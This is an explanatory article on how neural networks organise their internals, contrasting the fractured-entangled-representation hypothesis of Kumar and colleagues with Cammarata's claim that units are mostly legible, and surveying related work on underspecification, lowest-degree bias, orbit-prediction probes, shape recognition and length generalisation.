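Some language models seem to add with separate units for separate ranges of numbers, which may be part of a wider problem. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that gradient descent often produces networks with the right outputs but a poor internal organisation, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input. It is fractured if the network computes one concept in several separate places, and entangled if changing one concept disturbs unrelated ones. In an entangled image generator, the units that set a person's hair colour might also alter the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism and independent concepts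 do not interfere with each other.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers have mistaken orderly networks for tangled ones. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

### Networks that draw one picture

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so we can draw its activity as a picture too and follow the computation unit by unit. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

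The pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. The networks started small and grew, because NEAT occasionally added units and connections as well as changing weights. The website set no target. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, and found skulls, butterflies and thousands of other images.

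Kumar and colleagues took the evolved network that produced one of the skulls and converted its irregular web of connections into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers and activation functions but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. Its skull looked identical to the original.

The hidden units looked very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the twelve hidden layers was symmetric, although the output was. Many of its units showed fine, irregular patterns that did not resemble a skull. The two kinds of network differed in the same way when they drew a butterfly.

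### Changing one weight at a time

This could matter even when the pictures are the same. Suppose the brightness of a pixel should be 2|x|, which is symmetric about the centre line. A shared network computes |x| in one unit and multiplies it by 2. A split network computes ReLU(x) for the right half and ReLU(−x) for the left, and multiplies each by its own weight of 2. If we raise one of these weights from 2 to 3, the shared network gives 3 at both x = 1 and x = −1, while the split network gives 3 on one side and 2 on the other.

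Kumar and colleagues varied each weight of both skull networks in this way, one at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight moved the mouth up or down, changing another made an eye wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions, which almost always broke the symmetry. They displayed each network's most favourable sweeps and published the full set.

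The trained network might still have orderly features spread over combinations of units. To check, Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of the units' joint activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked tangled, while the evolved one produced meaningful variations of the skull.

Kumar and colleagues predict that a tangled network will generalise worse, produce fewer useful new ideas and learn less easily from further training. In the example, if we train both networks on the right half of a brighter picture, the shared network also brightens the left half, while the split network leaves it unchanged. They expect the harm to be greatest where training data are sparse, such as at the frontier of research. They also expect later learning to be repetitive, since a network with separate arithmetic for calculus and for physics would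 have to learn any improvement twice. The weight sweeps support these predictions only indirectly, because training changes many weights together, in directions that reduce the loss.

### What else differed between the networks

The comparison does not isolate gradient descent as the cause. The target was whatever image the evolved network happened to produce, so a compact mechanism for it was certain to exist. A photograph or a drawing from another source might not have had one.

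The evolved network also grew from a few units, whereas the trained one started as a dense network with random weights. Gradient descent could not reproduce the pictures on the original sparse networks. Some units apply a bell curve, which gives the same value for x and −x and so makes mirror symmetry easy to produce. These units cannot explain why the trained network was tangled, because both networks had them and networks made only of ReLU units were also tangled. But they may help explain how evolution found symmetry so early.

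Another difference is that people's choices shaped the skull network, and people like symmetric pictures. Minimising the pixel error on a single skull does not add this preference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and the later networks inherited it.

An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate the effect of the evolutionary algorithm from the effect of how people used it. They ran the algorithm, NEAT, with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choices, and it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. However, a larger network is not necessarily more tangled.

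### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture, with its colour at every pixel, to everything a language model would output in response to every prompt. The analogy shows that a network can behave flawlessly with a tangled mechanism, but not that large models are tangled, because their training differs in a way that could matter. Two separate halves fit the pixels of a single skull as well as one mirrored half does, so training on it gives no advantage to a network that reuses one half, whereas training on thousands of different skulls might. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment, and say that the network might switch to a unified representation or might just become more fractured while its loss fell.

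Their evidence from large models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but could not do the same with the words in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

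These failures have other possible explanations. Replacing every second word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a model trained on ordinary text may avoid doing it even if it has a single mechanism for finding positions. A shared mechanism can also fail because its input is poor, such as a badly represented ape's hand. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting mistake, and Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training data may have hidden the fracture without removing it. The skull shows that this is possible. But if failures count as evidence for the hypothesis and successes do not count against it, researchers can test it only by examining the models' internals.

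One such study examined Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by enclosing it at both ends. A transformer trained on lists of legal moves developed an internal record of the board. Kumar and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that the network updated this record using many local rules. One of these applied only when a player had just moved at A4 and there were pieces on B4 and C4. The real capture rule is the same everywhere on the board and in every direction, so the network had split a symmetric rule into special cases.

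### How identical functions can differ inside

The skull networks are one pair, but in a simpler setting we can describe every possible pair mathematically. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then by a matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

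Suppose a network with two hidden units must reproduce two items, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Here are three exact solutions, with the similarity of the items measured by the dot product of their hidden activity.

| Solution | Hidden activity for A | Hidden activity for B | Similarity | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 4 |
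| Sheared | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 6 |

The sheared network represents A and B as similar, although they are unrelated in the task, and its output weights cancel the overlap. With more items and more hidden units, almost any pattern of similarities is possible. Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the hidden activity of the items traced the outline of an elephant.

Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom, as in Theiss and colleagues' XOR networks, and the training data alone then determine the similarities. But these solutions can still differ by a rotation, so minimising this sum does not determine what any single unit responds to.

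This is a problem for researchers who compare networks with one another, or with brains, through their internal activity. One common method checks whether the same pairs of items are similar in both systems. Another checks whether a linear formula can predict one system's activity from the other's. Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift at random among solutions to a task. When nothing kept the weights or the hidden activity small, scores from the first method fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. How well linear prediction worked depended mainly on which kind of solution the networks had, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

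A close match can also be misleading. If we swap the two rows of W₂ in the plain network, its A and B outputs swap, but its hidden activity doesn't change.

Braun and colleagues found that, in these linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights favours the solutions whose similarities reflect the task. Low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not, since both depend only on the network's overall function. If we add small independent noise to every weight in the example, the sheared network's expected squared error is about 1.5 times that of the plain or rotated one.

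They also studied a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. In other tests, they added idle units or duplicated existing ones, which left the network's function exactly the same but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

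Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that training for prediction alone systematically produces fractured entangled representations. He bases this on a similar ambiguity in internal coordinates and reports no experiments. The ambiguity allows representations to be tangled, but it does not establish that training makes them so.

### Units with several meanings

In the rotated network, each unit responds to both items, so no unit has a meaning of its own. A linear network works equally well in any rotated coordinates. In a nonlinear network, the activation function acts on each unit separately, so single units could be natural parts to study, though for years most interpretability researchers thought they were not.

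The reason was polysemantic units, which respond to things that seem unrelated. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one unit responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers, describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic (2022) reported that units with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models.

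The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. A crude version fits three features into two numbers using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product with its direction and applies a ReLU. If only one feature is on, it reads as 1, and the other two give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. If two features are on, each reads as only 0.5, so the method works best for features that rarely occur together. The first of the two numbers is non-zero for all three features, so it has no single meaning.

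If networks pack features in this way, it is mostly arbitrary which features share a unit, and researchers would have to separate the features before studying them. They usually do this by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

However, a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, such as features that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units, as in the rotated network.

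### The case for legible units

Cammarata helped produce the original evidence for superposition but now thinks he misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog units. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in those units and that later units would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that might show this kind of storage and recovery. He also thinks the unit that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

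He has a similar explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable units. He argues that flaws in the architecture made the late layers learn badly, and that weak tools made them look worse. When he retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The units of small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those of large networks covered particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead have led smaller networks to pack more unrelated things into each unit.

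Language models had looked even less interpretable. In 2023, the median unit in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of units as interpretable. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counts each unit's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He finds that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

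Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact numbers, which depend on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it and on what counts as a single function. For example, a unit that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to red campaign hats and to people close to him. A unit for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often predicts the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it analysed only earlier words. For strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97 per cent of units are not arbitrary mixtures.

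He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit's meaning branches out during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think its inputs had nothing in common. Allowing such loose links makes the explanation harder to test, because an inventive observer can find one between many pairs of things.

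Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using descriptions of units to predict their behaviour. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of units, called experts. AI agents wrote a short description of each unit they examined, and a separate model used it to predict whether the unit would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. When a unit was switched off, simulating its strong activations from the description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage.

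Such results are hard to explain if units are arbitrary mixtures. But using random text as the alternative makes the test easy, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, occasionally, to tornadoes.

### Replies to the essay

The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes several reactions to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter is still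 an open question.

Hilton's figure does not directly contradict the 90 per cent. Someone could know what makes most units respond without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Working out how they combine is hard because so many units are involved. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the units in the chosen experts for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if one sentence could perfectly describe each unit, explaining a single token in the largest model would take about 286,000 sentences,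 too many for anyone to read through.

In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how much of the order comes from the units themselves. In two other mixture-of-experts models, units responded to few kinds of token partly because the model had already sorted the tokens between experts. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the units looked almost as selective. They have not yet tested the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

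Linda Linsefors takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in the hidden units of the MLP layers. Her reasons are that the residual stream has more need for compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She limits the claim to networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity has no need to compress.

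### A legible unit can still be a duplicate

Cammarata's findings mostly concern legibility, which is whether a person can describe what a unit does, while Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis mostly concerns unity, which is whether the network computes a concept once and reuses the result. The Othello rule for A4 is legible, but it is one of many fragments of a single rule. Similarly, a language model could have one legible unit for counting stationery and another for counting animals.

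The reverse is possible too. The rotated network represents each item once, along a single direction, but neither of its units has a clear meaning.

In Cammarata's large vision models, it is hard to infer one property from the other. When units for many kinds of car replace a single car unit, the network may be adding useful detail to a shared concept of a car, or it may be detecting wheels and windscreens separately for each kind. The units would be equally easy to label either way. To find out, researchers could alter the part that detects wheels on one kind of car and check whether recognition of the others also changes.

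The two sides disagree about the trained skull network, whose units were neither symmetric nor easy to describe. This network is a counterexample to the claim that all trained networks are orderly. But it is small and was trained on one picture, while Cammarata's evidence comes from models trained on millions of images or on large amounts of text. Both findings could be right if training on varied data makes units orderly.

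### Training a network to be regular

If gradient descent on a fixed target tends to produce tangled units, an extra term in the loss might prevent the tangling. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are UFOs Real?* with an auxiliary network called a unified factored organizer. Their team includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors.

The auxiliary network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. In the main picture experiment, the input is the activity of one hidden unit at all 65,536 pixels, and the narrow layer has two units. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct after this compression. The main network's loss is its pixel error plus a multiple of the reconstruction error, so training favours hidden units with regular patterns.

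Three details keep the main network from satisfying this penalty too cheaply or failing to learn the picture:

- Before reconstruction, the method rescales each unit's activity to a standard size, so shrinking the activity does not help.
- The penalty is zero for the first 1,000 steps and rises gradually until step 5,000, which gives the network time to start fitting the picture.
- The autoencoder learns only from the quarter of each unit's values that it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

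With the penalty, the network drew almost the same butterfly as without it, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry and shape much more closely. Gradient descent can therefore reach more regular solutions without Picbreeder's long history of human choices.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regularity speeds up grokking. They trained small transformers to divide modulo 97. With weight decay, a typical run fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. Adding the fastest version of the penalty cut the median number of steps to generalise about twelvefold over eight random starts. In networks without weight decay, the penalty cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures count only the transformer's steps, not the extra computation needed to train the autoencoder.

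The method suits division modulo a prime, which has a regular solution on circles that gives units simple repeating patterns. A list of arbitrary facts has no such solution, so the same penalty could slow learning there. The penalty also rewards regular activity, which is only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by a unified representation. If two units draw the same symmetric wing, each is as easy to reconstruct as it would be alone, so a network can keep the penalty low and still compute the same thing twice.

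## When does the form of the solution change how a network generalises?

A network can compute the same thing twice and still give the correct output on every input. If two networks agree on every input that can occur in training, they can generalise differently only on other inputs, or after further training changes their weights.

### Where two solutions can differ

If two networks disagree on a fraction δ of in-distribution inputs, a test of n such inputs includes at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. When δ is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 63 per cent chance of including a disagreement. When δ is zero, no in-distribution test can distinguish the networks.

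A small δ can also limit how often two networks disagree when the input distribution changes. If no input becomes more than 20 times as likely as before, two networks that disagreed on 0.1 per cent of inputs will disagree on at most 2 per cent. This limit doesn't apply if the new distribution includes inputs that never occur in training.

On the strip of cells, cell 4 should turn on when exactly one of its neighbours, cells 3 and 5, is on. If cell 3 is off in every training strip, the training data cover only two of the four possible combinations of neighbour states. Four of the sixteen rules that use only these two neighbours then fit the data perfectly.

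| Cell 4 turns on when | Cell 3 on, cell 5 off | Cell 3 on, cell 5 on |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one neighbour is on (the true rule) | on | off |
| cell 5 is on | off | on |
| at least one neighbour is on | on | on |
| cell 5 is on and cell 3 is off | off | off |

All four rules are local, short and easy to state, so none of these properties picks out the right one.

### The lowest-degree solution

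*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe et al., 2023) studies which solution networks learn when training omits a whole region of possible inputs. Each input in the paper is +1 or −1. If +1 means off and −1 means on, the true rule for cell 4 is x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is cell 3 and x₂ is cell 5.

Every function of these two inputs has the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂. In training, x₁ is always 1, so the function reduces to (a + b) + (c + d)x₂. It fits the data whenever a + b = 0 and c + d = 1, which leaves infinitely many solutions. The lowest-degree solution has the smallest possible coefficient on the product x₁x₂, so d = 0 and c = 1. Among the solutions that remain, it has the smallest coefficients on single inputs, so b = 0 and therefore a = 0. The result is x₂, the rule that copies cell 5.

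When x₁ = −1, the right answer is −x₂, so this solution is wrong on every unseen input. That makes the simplest solution by degree the worst of the four, because the other two wrong rules in the table would each be right in one of the two unseen cases.

Gradient descent can reach this solution because products of inputs are often weaker features than single inputs. Suppose a linear model uses the features εx₂ and ε²x₁x₂, where ε is small. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest weights, which has c = 1/(1 + ε²) and d = ε²/(1 + ε²). Its prediction on an unseen input is (c − d)x₂.

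| ε | Prediction when x₁ = −1 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −x₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.6x₂ | −x₂ |
| 0.1 | 0.98x₂ | −x₂ |

When the features are equally strong, the model gives no answer on the unseen inputs. As the product feature weakens, the model moves towards the lowest-degree solution and becomes confidently wrong.

Features of this kind arise in a random features model, a network with fixed random hidden units and a trained output layer. If the hidden weights have size ε, a product of k inputs typically has a strength of about εᵏ. Abbe and colleagues prove that such models learn the lowest-degree solution. They prove the same for two types of linear network, which have no nonlinear functions: deep diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and two-layer fully connected networks. Linear networks cannot multiply inputs together, so for them the result means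 only that they learn a constant in place of an input that never varies. If the target is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in the training data, they learn 1 + x₂.

Other networks follow the pattern less strictly. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, some transformers came close to the lowest-degree solution. Larger learning rates led to "leaky" solutions that included some higher-degree terms, as did wide networks that strongly reshape their features.

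The result also depends on the kind of input. With inputs of ±1, different products are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, which makes the proof easier. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the result to other inputs for random features models with small hidden weights, enough hidden units and a polynomial activation function. It also gives an example where larger hidden weights break the pattern.

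Changing the architecture can remove the problem. If a network applies the same weights at every cell, it can learn the missing cases from cell 8, whose left neighbour is on in some training strips. Only the true rule then fits the data.

### Equal scores and unequal solutions

When a network has only a weak preference between solutions, chance can decide which one it learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times, varying only the random choices in the fine-tuning.

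On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one gives the wrong answer on such pairs. Few sentences in the training data would have penalised this shortcut.

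In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several fields. For example, they compared networks that detected diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks performed about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

Researchers can detect this kind of freedom by training a network several times and looking for inputs on which the copies disagree, but agreement between copies is not evidence that they are right. In the strip example, a model with very small random hidden weights would learn to copy cell 5 in almost every run.

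The problem has persisted in more recent networks. Neuroscientists use vision models to predict how neurons in monkeys' brains respond to images. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that appeared to predict this activity equally well. The researchers then used the models to generate images that should make neurons fire at precise levels, and showed them to monkeys while recording from their brains. This harder test separated the models, because a fault in what a model had learned about neurons could affect the images it generated.

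### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

All these tests keep the task the same and change the inputs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes the task instead. It tests whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which it could use to answer other questions about the same orbits.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets moving round a sun in simulations based on Newton's laws. Half the sequences gave the positions every week and half gave them every six months. The training set contained ten million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. The model predicted each position from the earlier ones, and on new solar systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

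A network can predict orbits accurately without calculating any force. If a planet on a circular orbit moves through 60 degrees between observations, its next position, measured from the sun, is its present position minus its previous one. For example, if it was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87), it will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). For any angle θ, the next position is 2cos θ times the present position minus the previous one, and a network can work out θ from earlier observations. This formula holds for circular orbits under any law of attraction. Predicting ellipses is harder, but a network can still extrapolate the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits before Isaac Newton explained them.

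To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the state, fine-tuned the transformer on each one, and examined its predictions for other inputs. If the transformer had learned to represent orbits in terms of the state, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, its predictions often differed between similar states and matched between very different ones.

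The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When fine-tuned on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched the transformer's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

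| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. But when the researchers trained a comparison model on the true state, symbolic regression recovered the right law from its predictions every time. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of a single law.

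The five formulas are weaker evidence for five separate rules than they may seem. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no simple formula fits well, so erratic predictions could also produce a different formula for each sample.

The force test also requires information that an orbit barely contains. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but when the sun is much heavier, the planet's path hardly depends on that mass. The sun's small movement could reveal it, but the transformer received positions only to the nearest 0.014 astronomical units (the Earth is one unit from the sun), and Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 units. The comparison model did not have this problem because the true state includes the masses. Still, a transformer that had learned the law but could not infer a planet's mass should have predicted forces that weaken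 with distance. The missing mass also matters less within our solar system, where the training examples could reveal the scale of the force on each planet.

### Knowing just enough of the state

Vafa and colleagues found a more specific explanation for such failures in two simpler settings: Othello, and a line of five positions on which a player moves left, moves right or stays put. On the line, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the same state, position 2. In each setting, the researchers trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them on small datasets that gave every state a random label of 0 or 1.

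The probe then gave two scores, each with a perfect value of 1. The first measures how consistently a network makes the same prediction for sequences that end in the same state, and the second measures how well it separates sequences that end in different states.

| Network | Same state, same prediction | Different states separated |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network), five positions | 0.782 | 0.921 |
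| Transformer, five positions | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer without earlier training, Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The transformer's top-ranked next move was always legal on the line and legal about 90 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet learning to predict Othello moves did not improve its consistency score and lowered its score for separating boards.

The researchers suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. On the line, a player at position 2, 3 or 4 can make any move, so a network that only has to predict a legal move can treat these positions alike. In Othello, two different boards can also have the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the reconstructed board had the same legal moves as the real one. Across all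 the networks in both settings, sequences leading to different states received more similar predictions if those states had the same legal moves.

The team also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three other tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces. Networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks too. This gives some support to Kumar and colleagues' prediction that two networks with the same outputs can differ in how well they learn something new. But the probe measures behaviour after fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the weaker networks had the fractured mechanisms that Kumar and colleagues describe.

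*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the finding about orbits but objects that the reason for the failure remained unclear. It attributes the kind of model a transformer learns to its inductive biases. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into its architecture. Orbit data can therefore be enough to find the law if the network already has the right inductive biases.

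### When networks are too local

For cellular automata, the goal is to learn a local rule. Recognising an object often requires using its overall outline instead, because that may be the only thing that stays the same from one picture to another. In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network can identify it from small patches of fur, just as a network trained on the doubled strips can use cell 9 in place of cell 3.

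Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University separated these cues in a study that the journal *iScience* published in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They altered the pictures in three ways:

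- A solid black silhouette kept the outline but removed everything inside it.
- A patch of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline.
- Many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept its internal details but destroyed the large outline.

No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than the people.

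Earlier in 2026, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues found a similar gap in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, which tested 50 people and 1,038 networks. The networks did as well as the people on full-colour images of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels, but far worse on black-and-white images in which only fragments of the outline remained.

These results do not mean that networks ignore shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a test with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, five leading networks chose the object with that shape in 35 per cent of trials and the one with that texture in 27 per cent. People, who were told which cue to use, identified the shape in 87 per cent of trials and the texture in 56 per cent.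 The networks had no such instructions, but that cannot explain the whole gap in recognising shapes, because they chose either of the two objects in only about 62 per cent of trials, still well below people's 87 per cent for shape alone.

Some silhouettes are also easy for current systems. Inside Government (2026) reports that in tests by Katherine Storrs and Gene Tang, AI tools recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, but the tools struggled with other images from tests that neurologists use with stroke patients. A system can recognise distinctive outlines and still score lower than people on average across 48 categories.

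Researchers disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks makes them rely on texture, and that more data will not change this. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi et al., 2025) provides some support for this. The study used pairs of images made from the same patches, arranged to show different objects. A network that only adds up evidence from patches cannot tell the two apart. As expected, BagNet, which can use only small patches, did no better than guessing.

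The best scores came from transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text. These networks depended on connections between distant parts of the image, and their performance collapsed when the researchers blocked those connections. This suggests that training matters as well as architecture, since a network that can combine distant patches may still learn to rely on local ones. Networks that did well on the anagrams also tended to do better on other shape-dependent tests, such as recognising objects in noisy images.

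### Inputs longer than any in training

New inputs often fall outside the training data because of their length. For example, a network might learn to add numbers of up to ten digits and then have to add twenty-digit numbers. Success on such inputs is called length generalisation.

Abbe and colleagues relate this problem to their result on unseen inputs. Suppose a network has four input places but is trained only on three-item inputs, with the last place set to +1. The true rule for parity is x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the lowest-degree solution is x₁x₂x₃, which ignores the last place. This solution is always right on three-item inputs, but on four-item inputs it is wrong whenever the last item is −1, which is half the time if the inputs are random.

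The lowest-degree solution does not always predict how a transformer behaves on unseen inputs, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues give a counterexample in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They conjecture instead that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language, solves the task at every length. RASP's instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can perform, such as comparing each item with all the earlier ones or taking an average. The restricted version also forbids most arithmetic on positions, which is difficult for transformers to learn.

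Copying a list shows how the condition works. If no item occurs twice, a transformer can copy the list by finding the item it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows it. For the list 7, 3, 9, 2, after writing 7, it finds the 7 in the original and writes 3. The same short program works for a list of any length. In the list 7, 3, 7, 2, however, the item after a 7 could be 3 or 2, so the program has to keep track of its position. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers extended copying to longer lists when the items were all different, but not when they repeated.

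Ordinary addition is difficult for a similar reason, because the network has to match each digit with the one in the same column of the other number. Transformers could add longer numbers than they had seen in training when each pair of digits had a matching label before it and the answer was written from right to left, which makes the carry available when the network needs it.

Parity also became easier when the network wrote out its intermediate steps. After each item, the network can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each record depends only on the previous record and the current item, so the network can repeatedly apply a local rule instead of one that depends on the whole input. Locality and symmetry help here too, because the network can reuse a step it has already learned.

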